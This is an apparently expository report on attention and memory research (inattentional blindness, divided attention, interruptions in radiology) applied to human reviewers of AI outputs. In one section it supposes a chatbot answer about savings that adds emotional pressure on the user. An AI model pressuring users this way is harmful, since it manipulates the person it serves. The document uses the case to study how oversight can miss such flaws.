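*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change between two views of the same thing. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct one function, and the agent also alters a time limit elsewhere. She may read the new limit carefully and still miss the change, because she would have to remember the old one. A diff removes the need to remember by marking what changed. A similar aid helps radiologists compare old and new mammograms. Wu and Wolfe report that alternating the two images in the same place on the screen, rather than showing them side by side, cut reading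 time by about 15% and improved accuracy by about 6%.

Reviewers may also miss a second error after finding a first. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that one finding satisfies the reader, who then stops looking. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that it accounted for 22% of the 1,269 errors that a US Army medical centre reviewed over eight years. Wu and Wolfe say that later research has undermined the theory behind the name. In one study of chest X-rays, readers had usually looked at the second abnormality, often for some time, but failed to report it. A reviewer who finds a false date in the first paragraph of an AI answer and misses an invented quotation in the third may also have read to the end. Inattentional blindness does not explain her miss, because she was looking for errors of this kind throughout.

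The same goes for a code reviewer who is looking for security holes and misses one. Reviewers are more likely to miss such holes when they are rare. Hults and colleagues think failures of divided attention may well be more common in medicine than true inattentional blindness, and this is probably also true of reviewing AI outputs. Reviewers know that AI systems make mistakes and are there to find them, so only an unusual kind of flaw would be completely unexpected.

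### A gorilla in the lungs

Trained searchers can miss unexpected objects too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search stacks of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last stack. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, though 12 of them had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it.

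Wu and Wolfe describe a scheme, developed by Kundel and colleagues, that classifies missed abnormalities by how the reader's eyes moved. In a *search error*, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a *recognition error*, she looks at it briefly and moves on with no sign of interest. In a *decision error*, she looks at it for a long time or keeps returning to it, then decides not to report it. In one study, about 30% of clinicians' missed lung nodules were due to search errors, 25% to recognition errors and 45% to decision errors. The radiologists who missed the gorilla spent an average of nearly six seconds on the images containing it, but looked at the gorilla itself for only about a third of a second. Wu and Wolfe conclude that most of them made recognition errors.

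The radiologists probably missed the gorilla because of their *attentional set*, the features that a person is looking for. Nodules are small, white and round, and a dark gorilla has none of those features. Other experiments support this explanation. Hults and colleagues report that people who count the movements of black shapes and ignore white ones notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and that the reverse is true when they count white shapes. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which participants missed 29% of unexpected shapes in the colour they were following and 87% of those in the colour they were ignoring.

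By analogy, a rater who is checking names, dates and figures might overlook other kinds of flaws, such as a missing warning. The analogy is loose because a radiologist can rule out most of a scan by its appearance, while a rater has to read a sentence to tell whether it contains a checkable fact.

More viewing time does little to reduce inattentional blindness, though it might reduce ordinary misses. Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, found that people who noticed an unexpected moving object did so soon after it appeared. Doubling or tripling its time on screen barely changed how many people noticed it. If reading works similarly, a reviewer who doesn't notice an unexpected flaw when she first reaches it will gain little from leaving the page open. Rereading might help more, especially with a new question in mind, but these experiments did not test that.

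None of the radiologists had a second task. A study by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues review, is more useful evidence of how demanding work affects noticing. Surgeons watched a video of an operation containing two objects that didn't belong there, a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Some surgeons counted the movements of two instruments, while others simply watched. Only 8% of those who counted noticed the swab, against 47% of those who watched. Nearly everyone noticed the suture (90% and 91%). Counting seems to have narrowed attention to the middle of the scene. Still, the study compares one demanding task with none, whereas a rater with a podcast on has two tasks. Surgeons who noticed the suture first may also have started looking for other objects, which would have raised the figures for the swab.

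### A stray sentence in a medical report

Written reports resemble AI answers much more than scans or videos do. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave each of 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one, and asked them to describe any abnormalities, grade their seriousness and propose a next step. In the middle of one report, between two remarks about the patient's bones, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence. Some physicians got a line from the television series *Doctor Who* warning the reader not to blink, and others got a normal finding from an eye examination, unrelated to the scan.

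Among people who had the television line, 75.0% detected it (about 33 of 44), compared with 21.7% of those who had the eye examination (about 10 of 46). People who helped pilot the study readily found the inserted text once the researchers told them to look for it, so it was visible enough to find.

The study meets the first of Hults and colleagues' conditions well, because the researchers gave a false reason for the study and showed each physician only one stray sentence. The main task fits less well. A physician could list a patient's abnormalities without noticing a line from a television programme, but the instruction to describe abnormalities may have prompted physicians to look for anything odd.

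The biggest weakness is how Kates and colleagues measured noticing. They counted only physicians who circled the stray sentence, underlined it or commented on it unprompted, and never asked the physicians whether they had seen it. Someone who noticed that the patient's pupils were normal had much less reason to write anything, because she had been asked for abnormalities. The gap between 75.0% and 21.7% therefore combines a difference in noticing with a difference in what seemed worth mentioning, and the data can't separate them. Kates and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how many people detected the text.

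The study also doesn't measure how multitasking affects what people miss, because the physicians had no second task and sat in a conference room with few distractions. Kates and colleagues suspect that people would miss more in a busy clinic, but they didn't test this.

Even so, the result is a warning for people who review AI answers. A sentence about pupils sounds like it belongs in a medical report, just as Moses sounds like he belongs in the story of the Ark. Language models produce text that sounds right for its genre, so a misplaced sentence in an AI answer will usually be more like the one about pupils than the one about television. Reviewers may also notice an error and not act on it. Only one participant said they would contact the radiology department about the stray text.

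### Do people who notice nothing see nothing?

The usual test of inattentional blindness asks people whether they noticed anything unusual and takes "no" to mean they saw nothing unusual. Nartker and colleagues challenged that inference in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants in total. They suspected that some people say "no" because they are unsure what they saw, or because admitting they noticed something might suggest they had neglected their task.

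In their first experiment, 374 people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at one side of the screen along with the cross. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

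Later experiments added trials on which nothing unexpected appeared. Nartker and colleagues could then measure the false-alarm rate, which studies of inattentional blindness had lacked, and use it to calculate sensitivity and criterion. In the largest experiment, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a box. When an extra shape crossed the box, 71.0% said they had noticed something, compared with 7.2% when there was no extra shape. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of 2.01 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, which means that people leaned towards saying "no". With the same sensitivity and no leaning either way, they would have missed about 16% of the shapes instead of 29%, so on this model caution about saying "yes" accounts for nearly half of the apparent blindness in that experiment.

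However, people who said "no" retained only a little sensitivity. In the largest experiment, their d' was 0.12 for the shape's colour and 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle. Without bias, those values correspond to about 52% and 55% correct answers. These people showed no reliable knowledge of which side the shape had been on.

These results also describe the group rather than each person, because everyone contributed only one trial and the researchers pooled the answers as if they came from a single "super subject". A group could score 63.6% if everyone had a faint impression of the line, or if 27% saw it clearly and the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues tried to address this by examining 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing. That group also did better than chance, with a d' of 0.34. But the 601 people who were only moderately confident did not do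 reliably better than chance, which is odd if awareness fades as confidence in "no" rises. A few of the highly confident people may also have seen the line and denied it.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* appeared in *eLife* alongside comments from its reviewers and editors. One reviewer called Nartker and colleagues' conclusion "modest but important" and took it to be about poor methods of collecting reports after the event. The editors found the evidence convincing. Neither judgement implies that people are partly *aware* of what they deny noticing, which is the paper's bolder suggestion. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that information can influence a guess unconsciously, though they think this explanation is less likely. On a rival account, people see the unexpected object and immediately forget it. Some forgetting is compatible with the new results, but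 it can't be the whole explanation, because people who denied noticing the object could still, as a group, report some of its features afterwards.

For reviewing, the size of the remaining sensitivity matters more than whether it is conscious. A rater who compares two answers has to choose one, much as Nartker's participants had to choose a side. A flaw that she would deny having noticed might therefore make her slightly more likely to choose the better answer. This is speculative, because the experiments tested colours, shapes and positions, while most errors in AI answers are errors of meaning. There is some evidence that the remaining sensitivity doesn't extend to meaning. Nartker and colleagues mention a study in which the brain activity of people with inattentional blindness did not differ between words and meaningless strings of letters.

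The criticism also applies to the stray sentences in the radiology reports. Kates and colleagues had no group that read unaltered reports, and they did not follow up with a forced-choice question. A physician who left the sentence about the eye examination unmarked may have had some impression that it was out of place.

### Are experts better at noticing the unexpected?

Hults and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether expertise helps people notice the unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers and 58% of trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. But when anaesthetists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students noticed the patient's head move, compared with only 42% of the anaesthetists. The anaesthetists' experience may have led them to focus on other parts of the scene. In a larger survey, 699 anaesthetists and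 residents examined a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Fewer than 5% reported it, with little difference between experienced and inexperienced participants.

Experience did not clearly protect radiologists from missing a real disease either. In a study by Williams and colleagues, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass. Two-thirds of them failed to report the mass, and neither years of experience nor the number of scans they read each week predicted who reported it. In the study by Kates and colleagues, senior physicians detected the stray text more often than residents (60.7% against 43.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 28 senior physicians, the study could easily have failed to detect a real advantage.

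Expertise could make people more or less likely to notice something unexpected. Experts do the main task with less effort, which may leave attention for surprises, but they also have a firmer idea of what is relevant and spend less time on everything else. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the surprise falls within their field. A gun is relevant to every traffic stop, so experienced officers may half expect one. An experienced programmer might notice a strange file deletion in AI-written code sooner than a beginner, yet be no quicker to notice a comment that insults a customer.

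General mental ability doesn't seem to help people much in noticing unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples in which tests of working memory, fluid intelligence and attentional control did not strongly predict who would notice one. This may be partly because a single yes-or-no answer is a noisy measure of a person's ability to notice, which makes any correlation harder to find. If the finding is right, an employer could use tests to choose raters who will catch more of the errors they are looking for, but not raters who will notice unexpected ones. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with different expectations or goals, who may be looking for things the first reviewer doesn't expect.

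### A rater who checks the facts and misses the tone

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her savings into a fixed-term account. The answer gives the correct interest rate, early withdrawal penalty and closing date. It also says that people who love their families don't put this off. A rater who has been told to check every factual claim checks the rate, the penalty and the date, and marks the answer as sound. Is this inattentional blindness?

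Whether a reviewer's failure to notice emotional pressure in an answer counts as inattentional blindness depends first on what she expected. If every answer that day has been neutral and nobody has mentioned tone, the pressure may be completely unexpected. If she flagged a bullying answer last week, she may still be watching for another. Her task, at least, fits the definition, because she can check three facts without registering the pressure. It would no longer fit if her form had a box labelled "any other problems". Hults and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is looking for a fracture but has been told to report anything else unusual, which makes spotting other abnormalities part of the job.

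We can't tell from her mark of "sound" whether she noticed the pressure. She may have found the remark distasteful but thought it outside her remit, in which case she followed her instructions correctly and whoever wrote them is at fault. She may have taken it for ordinary sales talk, or her mind may have wandered during that sentence. The case resembles the gorilla study only if she was attending to the facts and the pressure failed to register. Even then the resemblance is imperfect, because recognising manipulation requires interpreting what a sentence is meant to do to its reader, whereas anyone can recognise a gorilla at a glance.

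A researcher could separate some of these possibilities by giving many raters a run of neutral answers followed by this one. Other raters would get a final answer with the same facts but no pressure, to measure the false-alarm rate. Immediately afterwards, each rater would say whether anything about the final answer seemed unusual, then choose which of two sentences had appeared in it. Finally, she would reread the answer with tone in mind. A rater who still sees nothing wrong with the pressuring answer has a different idea of manipulation, not a problem with attention. Each rater could take part only once, because the questions would make her more watchful.

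If the instructions instead say "check the facts, and flag any answer that puts pressure on the user", the pressure in the same answer is no longer unexpected, and a rater who misses it has missed something she was told to look for. Researchers can plant many such answers and calculate her sensitivity and criterion. Training and selection also become more promising, because ability predicts performance better when people know what they are looking for.

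Some evidence suggests that naming the target helps. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients who all had a certain type of lesion. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in all but 4.5 of the patients on average. Because every patient had a lesion, the study can't show whether the instruction improved the radiologists' sensitivity or made them more willing to report one. But in another study, radiologists who had been told that a patient was donating a kidney or a liver searched that organ more thoroughly, yet found no more abnormalities in it than in the other organ.

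The wording of the instruction probably matters too. Wu and Wolfe describe a laboratory task in which people looked for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or hats. They found the specific pictures easily but missed over 30% of the category items, even though they knew to look for them. "Manipulative tone" is a broad category, while "any claim that the user must act now" is narrower and may be easier to keep in mind while checking interest rates, but it would not cover the remark about loving one's family. A team that cares about both facts and tone might do better to assign them to different raters.

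An instruction can also have no effect. If the sentence about pressure is on page nine of guidelines that the rater read a month ago, she may think about tone no more than if nobody had mentioned it. A reminder might help her, as it did in Lu and colleagues' study, where participants under a memory load judged emails better after a short reminder about phishing. An easy way to test this is to put a one-line reminder above the answer. If she then catches the pressure, she could already recognise it but had forgotten to look. If she still misses it, she may need training in what manipulation looks like, or fewer things to check at once.

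## What reviewers remember after divided attention

A reviewer can notice and understand a sentence but be unable to recall it ten minutes later. This matters little when she is approving a single permission prompt, because she decides before she forgets. It matters more when she is reviewing a long output, where judging one page depends on remembering earlier ones, or repeating a review, where she has to know what she objected to last time.

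### Noticing, understanding and encoding

Suppose an AI-written plan for a customer database begins by stating that the company deletes customer records after 90 days. A reviewer notices the sentence if it registers with her, and understands it if she could explain what it commits the company to. She *encodes* it if she forms a memory of it, and *retrieves* it if she later recalls that memory. If she can't recall the 90-day limit when she reaches page nine, any of these steps may have failed, so she may have noticed the sentence and still forgotten it.

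To isolate encoding, experimenters need some sign that people took in each item when they saw it. *Effects of divided attention at encoding and retrieval* (Craik, Eftekhari and Binns, 2018) came close to providing this. Before each word, 48 students saw a yes-or-no question about its first letter, rhyme or meaning (is "artist" related to "picture"?), which they answered by pressing a key. During some lists they also listened to a stream of digits and called out whenever they heard three odd ones in a row. They later remembered fewer words from those lists, and the loss was about as large for words they had judged for meaning as for words whose first letter they had checked. A distracted reviewer might likewise judge each paragraph correctly as she reads it but remember little of it to compare with the next.

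### A second task during study and during recall

The standard experiment on this question comes from *The effects of divided attention on encoding and retrieval processes in human memory* (Craik, Govoni and colleagues, 1996). In four experiments, people heard lists of words or word pairs and later tried to remember them. They also did a second task on a screen, answering by hand so that it did not compete with listening or speaking. When they did this task while studying the list, they remembered far less. When they did it while remembering, they lost little or nothing, but their responses in the second task slowed more than during study, especially when they had to recall the words without cues.

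Naveh-Benjamin, Craik and colleagues (2000) used a closely similar design in *Asymmetry between encoding and retrieval processes*. Twenty-four students heard 12 unrelated word pairs, did mental arithmetic for about half a minute, then heard the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. With full attention, they recalled an average of 8.02 words. When they also had to press keys to follow a white rectangle between boxes on a screen, they recalled 5.90 words if they did this during study, a drop of 26%, and 7.40 if they did it during recall, a drop of 8% that was not statistically reliable.

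Recall still takes effort. In the experiment by Craik and colleagues (2018), students caught 96% of the runs of odd digits when they had nothing else to do, 57% while studying words, 73% while recalling them and 62% while trying to recognise them. In a second experiment, people kept up their accuracy in recognising words by taking longer over each decision. *Impact of process interference on memory encoding and retrieval processes* reports a similar result for recall, which was slower under a second task but not significantly worse. A reviewer trying to remember page one with a meeting going on in the background may therefore need more time, and she could do worse than these students if a deadline prevents her from taking it.

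Divided attention also disrupts retrieval more when the second task uses words. In the five experiments reported in *Divided attention and memory* (2000), Fernandes and Moscovitch had students recall a list aloud while monitoring either words or digits. Monitoring words disrupted recall more than monitoring digits did. When students did the second task while studying the list, it greatly impaired their memory regardless of the material it used. In a follow-up, *Factors modulating the effect of divided attention during retrieval of words*, judging the sounds of nonsense words disrupted recall far more than judging the meaning of pictures, so the interference seems to come partly from processing word sounds and not only from processing meaning. The type of memory test also matters. According to *Investigating effects of divided attention at test on memory accessibility and precision*, studies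 that test recall often do find that divided attention during retrieval impairs performance. Reviewers usually have to rely on recall because the earlier pages are no longer in front of them.

### Why encoding suffers more

One explanation is that forming a memory requires the same central decision-making that Pashler's bottleneck account describes. Naveh-Benjamin and colleagues tested this by making the rectangle task harder in two ways. Using six boxes instead of three made each decision harder, while pressing each key twice added movement but hardly any thought. When people did the task while studying the words, the extra boxes cut recall from about 6.3 words to 5.5, but the extra keypresses made no difference. Neither change had much effect when people did the task during recall instead. If this carries over to review, a reviewer who fidgets or eats while reading should remember more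 than one who answers quick questions from a colleague.

Distracted people may also encode words more superficially. The same researchers measured how much people recalled after various study times when they thought about the words' meaning, sound or appearance. If a second task only took time away, distracted people would recall as much as people who thought about meaning for a correspondingly shorter time. They recalled less, which suggests that they had slipped into shallower ways of studying. The 2018 result is some evidence against this explanation, because the students had to consider the meaning of some words and the second task harmed their memory of those words just as much. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, since a person can answer one question about a word's meaning and then think no further about it.

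A third explanation is that there is no real difference between encoding and retrieval. Guez and Naveh-Benjamin (2013), in *The Asymmetrical Effects of Divided Attention on Encoding and Retrieval Processes*, point out that most experiments measure what people later remember from the study period. For the test, they measure only how well people remember while taking it, not what they later remember of the test itself. So Guez and Naveh-Benjamin had twenty-two students study words, take a recognition test in which half of the words were new, and then take a second test that included some of those new words. The students always took the second test with full attention. The task used to divide attention was sorting tones by pitch.

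| Experiment | What people remembered | Full attention | Second task during study | Second task during first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveh-Benjamin and colleagues | Words recalled, of 12 | 8.02 | 5.90 | 7.40 |
| Guez and Naveh-Benjamin | Studied words, at the first test (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Guez and Naveh-Benjamin | New words from the first test, at the second test (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

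Students who sorted tones during the first test did well on it, but they later had a poor memory of the words that first appeared in it. Guez and Naveh-Benjamin conclude that a second task disrupts how people record what is happening, whether they are studying or remembering at the time.

I find this is the most useful of the three for thinking about review, because a reviewer never has a separate test period.

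A reviewer reads each new page while remembering earlier ones. If she listens to a podcast while reading page five, she may still recall page one well enough to check page five against it, but later be unable to say what she read there or what she concluded.

The timing of a distraction also matters within a single item. Bartl, Kliegl and Bäuml (2025), in *The pretesting effect under divided attention*, asked students to learn loosely related word pairs, such as "train" and "plane". For some pairs, the students had to guess the second word before they saw it, and guessing improved their later recall even though nearly all the guesses were wrong. The benefit remained when they sorted digits into odd and even while guessing, but disappeared when they did so while the right answer was on the screen. Similarly, reviewers sometimes predict what a function should do before reading it. The prediction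 may help them remember the function, but probably only if they give it their full attention while reading it.

### Facts, links and sources

A reviewer could forget the link between two details, remembering "90 days" but not that it applied to customer records. She could also forget the source of a fact, remembering that the company deletes customer records after 90 days but not whether she read this in the AI's plan or in the company's policy.

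The students who chased rectangles were recalling pairs of unrelated words, so their results clearly show that dividing attention during study harms memory for links. It is less certain that links suffer more than single facts. Castel and Craik (2003) found a larger loss for pairings than for the words in them, but in experiments by Naveh-Benjamin and his colleagues, young adults lost about as much of both. Even if the losses are equal, losing links would hurt reviewers more, because a number is of little use in checking a plan unless the reviewer knows what it refers to.

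The evidence on sources comes mostly from experiments in which people say how they recognise something. They answer "remember" if they can recall details of when they encountered it, and "know" if it is merely familiar. Rosenstreich and Goshen-Gottstein (2015), in *Recollection-Based Retrieval Is Influenced by Contextual Variation at Encoding*, found that dividing attention during study reduced this recollection of context, while dividing it during the test had essentially no effect on it. They also cite work by Yonelinas in which divided attention during study reduced "remember" answers but hardly changed "know" answers. On this view, distracted people find something familiar but don't know where it came from. Some psychologists reply that "remember" just means a stronger memory, so distraction weakens one kind of memory rather than removing a separate one. On either account, a distracted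 reviewer has trouble saying where she read something.

AI outputs often repeat claims, which is a hazard because people tend to rate statements they have met before as more likely to be true. A reviewer who half-remembers a 90-day rule when it comes up again on page six may take its familiarity as a sign that she has already checked it. Naveh-Benjamin and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which divided attention during study impaired memory for how often things appeared, where they appeared and in what order. Order matters to anyone who reviews several versions of an output and needs to know which contained the fault.

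### Protecting what matters most

In *Responsible attention*, Murphy and Castel (2022) tested whether distracted people forget only trivial things, which would make forgetting less harmful. They gave each word in a list a value from 1 to 20 points. Their 96 students could bet on a word, winning its points if they later recalled it and losing them if they didn't. Some of the students had to classify tones as high or low while they studied.

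The distracted students recalled 44% of the words, against 51% for the others, and scored about 35 points per list against 45. They still strongly favoured the valuable words, but were somewhat less selective, and this difference was statistically significant. Each extra point of value multiplied the odds of recalling a word by 1.22 with full attention and 1.18 with divided attention, or about sevenfold and fivefold over ten points.

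In another of their experiments, students had to favour what they needed to remember over what they could leave to an outside record, and the distracted students were as selective as the others. Murphy, Schwartz and Castel (2023) ran six further experiments and found that a second task during study impaired some forms of selectivity, while a second task during the test did not. The results vary with the task, but people under a light load can usually still prioritise important information.

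Distracted students were also better at predicting which word pairs they would recall. This doesn't conflict with Finley's finding that people can't predict how much multitasking will impair their performance compared with other people's, because someone may know which of two claims she is more likely to forget without knowing how many she will forget in total.

A reviewer's task is harder than these students', however, because the sentences she reads aren't marked with their value. She can tell that a deletion rule matters more than a remark about the colour of a button, but on page one she has no way to know which of forty sensible claims will conflict with something on page nine.

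### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

The memory that survives may also be wrong in a particular direction. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991) that distraction makes people believe false statements, even ones they have good reason to reject. He started from a disagreement between two seventeenth-century philosophers. Descartes thought that people understand a statement first and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it. Gilbert took Spinoza's side, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

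1. People accept a statement, at least briefly, in the act of understanding it.
2. Rejecting it is a further step, which takes time and effort.
3. A second task or an interruption can prevent that step.
4. Distracted people will therefore remember false statements as true more often, but will not remember true statements as false more often.

If Descartes were right, distraction should leave people equally unsure about both kinds of statement.

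*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested the third and fourth steps. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star", and a moment later the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone then sounded, and they had to press a button. In a later test, this interruption had barely changed how often participants correctly identified true statements (55% without it and 58% with it). But they correctly identified false statements less often (35%, down from 55%) and took more of them to be true. In another experiment, which bore on the first step, people who had read false statements about an imaginary animal without judging them were later more inclined to call them true.

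In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone showed that the effect could change a decision. Participants read crime reports in which red type marked false details, then recommended a prison sentence. When the false details made the crime look worse, participants who also had to watch for a particular digit recommended about 11 years, while undistracted participants recommended about 7. When the false details made the crime look milder, both groups recommended about 6.

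Later experiments have not supported the general claim that understanding a statement always means accepting it. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) noticed that learning that a monishna is *not* a star tells people almost nothing, so they have little to remember. When the researchers used statements that were informative even if false, interruption no longer made people remember them as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that distraction did not stop people from rejecting false statements on subjects they knew well. In *Plausibility Matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements, and people did not lean towards "true" for the implausible ones. If the general claim were right, plausibility should not have mattered at that stage.

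Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found that false details in their version of the crime reports influenced people's memory and judgement even when they had no other task, which challenges the role of distraction.

A simpler account can explain much of this without any automatic belief. Suppose people remember the label "true" or "false" with probability m, and otherwise guess "true" with probability g. Then

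probability of identifying a true statement = m + (1 − m)g

probability of identifying a false statement = m + (1 − m)(1 − g)

In a hypothetical case, people have a 0.5 chance of remembering whether a statement was labelled true or false (m) and, when they don't remember, a 0.7 chance of guessing "true" (g). They correctly identify 85% of true statements and 65% of false ones. If distraction lowers m to 0.2 and raises g to 0.8, they identify 84% and 36%. Their memory is worse for both labels, but accuracy falls substantially only for false statements. Street and Richardson (2015) give some support to this reading, since people leaned towards "true" less when they could say they were unsure.

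A narrower risk remains, which is that distracted people may forget that a statement was false. If it sounds plausible and they know little about the subject, they will probably treat it as true. Many errors in AI outputs fit that description. But participants in the Hopi and crime experiments were told which statements were false, so the results apply to a reviewer who has already found an error and is interrupted before she writes it down. They don't show how likely she was to find it.

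### When page nine contradicts page one

Suppose that, according to page one of the database plan, the company deletes customer records after 90 days, but according to page nine, support staff can look up any customer complaint from the past year. Each statement is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer can catch the fault only if she remembers the deletion rule when she reaches page nine and recognises the conflict. Little in the wording of page nine will remind her of the rule, because neither "delete" nor "90 days" appears there.

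Suppose, using invented numbers, that an undistracted reviewer has a 0.9 chance of remembering the rule and a 0.8 chance of recognising the conflict. If the two chances are independent, she catches the contradiction 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. If distraction lowers both to 0.6, she catches it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The individual chances fall by a third and a quarter, but her chance of catching the contradiction falls by half. No experiment in this section measured either chance for a document of this kind.

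The 36% figure assumes that the two steps are independent, which they probably are not. A tired or distracted reviewer may be poor at both steps, and an alert one good at both. Suppose half of a company's reviewers have a 0.9 chance at each step and the other half have 0.3. The average at each step is still 0.6, as before, but the alert half catch 81% of such contradictions and the others 9%, so the company catches 45% overall. With an average of 0.6 at each step, the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how often both steps fail together.

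When the distraction happens also matters. A phone call during page one should mainly weaken her memory of the deletion rule, and full attention on page nine won't restore it. Judging by the laboratory results, a phone call during page nine should do less to the memory itself, but it can still stop her from working out that the two sentences conflict. Those results may also overestimate how much she will recall, because the students in the experiments knew they were taking a memory test and often heard a cue. The reviewer gets no cue on page nine to think of page one, so she may fail to recall a rule that she could have recited if asked.

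If a reviewer is interrupted after rejecting a claim, she may later remember the claim but forget that she rejected it. Suppose page one says the company deletes records after 90 days. She notices that this is wrong, because the policy is two years, but a colleague calls before she makes a note. Finding her place again after the call would not remind her of the error. When page nine correctly promises two years, she may remember only the 90-day figure and flag the correct one as the mistake.

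Taking notes makes a reviewer less dependent on memory. If the distracted reviewer writes down the deletion rule and checks her notes on page nine, she will almost certainly have the rule available, and her chance of catching the contradiction rises from 36% to about 60%. Restoring her ability to recognise the conflict to 0.8, while leaving her memory at 0.6, would raise that chance only to 48%. However, it is hard to choose what to write down on page one. She could avoid some of that difficulty by searching the document for every other mention of customer records when she reaches page nine, which requires her to suspect a conflict but not to remember what the first page said.

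## Switching between outputs and resuming after interruptions

Alternating between two tasks usually takes longer than finishing one and then starting the other, even though the person never does both at once. A reviewer who moves between the outputs of several AI agents has to spend time recalling the purpose of each review, putting the last one out of her mind and finding her place. Switching may also make her miss errors, but researchers have found this much harder to demonstrate than the lost time.

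### Goals, residue and lost places

In *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching* (2001), Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans had people either repeat one task or alternate between two, such as sorting shapes by different rules. Alternating took longer, and the extra time grew when the rules were complicated and shrank when a cue showed which task came next. Because the two effects added together, the researchers argued that people switch in two stages, first changing their goal and then loading the rules for it.

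In the laboratory, switching tasks typically slows people by a fraction of a second, but a reviewer has more to bring back to mind. If she leaves the refund function for the database plan, she goes from checking day counts against the shop's policy to checking retention periods against a privacy policy, which she may have to reread. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* (Williams and Drew, 2017) cites a study of telecommunications workers who took twice as long on a task when a second one interrupted them.

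The previous task can also stay on a reviewer's mind. Sophie Leroy named this *attention residue* in *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?* (2009). She found that people who had to leave a task unfinished had trouble turning their attention to the next one and did worse on it. Finishing the first task was not enough by itself, but people switched more completely when they had finished it under time pressure, perhaps because the deadline stopped them from thinking about it further. A reviewer who leaves a diff while wondering about line 40 may still be wondering about it when she reads the next agent's work, so her attention may be divided even with only one output on the screen.

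Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's *memory-for-goals* account (2002) deals with the return to the first task. In their model, people act on whichever goal is most active in memory. A goal becomes more active each time they use it and less active as time passes, roughly according to

activation = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has used the goal and T is the time since she formed it. Suppose a reviewer has used the goal "check the day counts" 10 times in 100 seconds, which gives it an activation of 0. She then spends 300 seconds on another agent's output and uses the goal for that review 30 times. The old goal has sunk to −0.69 and the new one stands at 0.55. When she returns to the refund function, the wrong goal comes to mind more easily.

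According to Williams and Drew's summary of the model, people can keep the old goal active by rehearsing it during the interruption, and cues in their surroundings can revive it afterwards. A half-written comment at line 40 would be such a cue.

People can also remember the goal but forget which step they had reached. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (Drew, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory task in which people apply seven rules in a fixed order. Longer interruptions cause more memory errors in this task. Practice improves overall performance but makes people more likely to err just after an interruption, possibly because they no longer think about which step they are on. An experienced reviewer who works through a mental checklist could skip an item in the same way.

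### Radiologists who have to answer the phone

Someone reading a medical scan, like someone reviewing a long output, has to cover all of it and remember what they have covered. Williams and Drew first tested 26 students with no medical training, who searched 20 chest scans for lung nodules. During half of the scans, the students had to stop and mark ten sums as right or wrong, which took 38 seconds on average. Not counting that time, they spent an average of 197 seconds on each interrupted scan and 183 on the others. This 8% increase is a small effect (0.22 standard deviations). The students did not miss more nodules or raise more false alarms on the interrupted scans.

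Eye tracking showed that students lost their place after the sums and searched some areas twice, which probably explains the extra time. They resumed their search in the quarter of the lung they had just left only 23% of the time, no better than chance. For the next 30 seconds, 45% of their fixations fell on places they had already looked at, compared with 41% without an interruption. After that, the difference disappeared.

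Drew and colleagues tested the same idea with 18 radiologists at the University of Utah, who had 45 minutes to read 11 cases. Four of the cases contained abnormalities that radiologists had missed in real practice. About three minutes into two of those four, the phone rang and a recording of a doctor asked for a quick opinion on another patient. Answering took about 2.2 minutes, which the times below leave out. The researchers varied which cases they interrupted to balance out differences in difficulty.

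| Interruption | Minutes on interrupted case | Minutes on comparison case | Interrupted cases read correctly | Comparison cases read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 11.1 | 8.8 | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Second call | 7.0 | 7.1 | 47.1% | 41.1% |

Only the extra time after the first call was statistically significant. The effect was fairly large (η² = 0.23, meaning the interruption accounted for 23% of the relevant variation in time). Drew and colleagues were surprised that a single earlier call seemed to be enough practice to remove the delay.

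The accuracy figures are too imprecise to rule out harm from the calls. If we treat the two cases in each pair as independent, the drop of 17 percentage points after the first call has a standard error of about 16 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 49 points to a gain of about 15.

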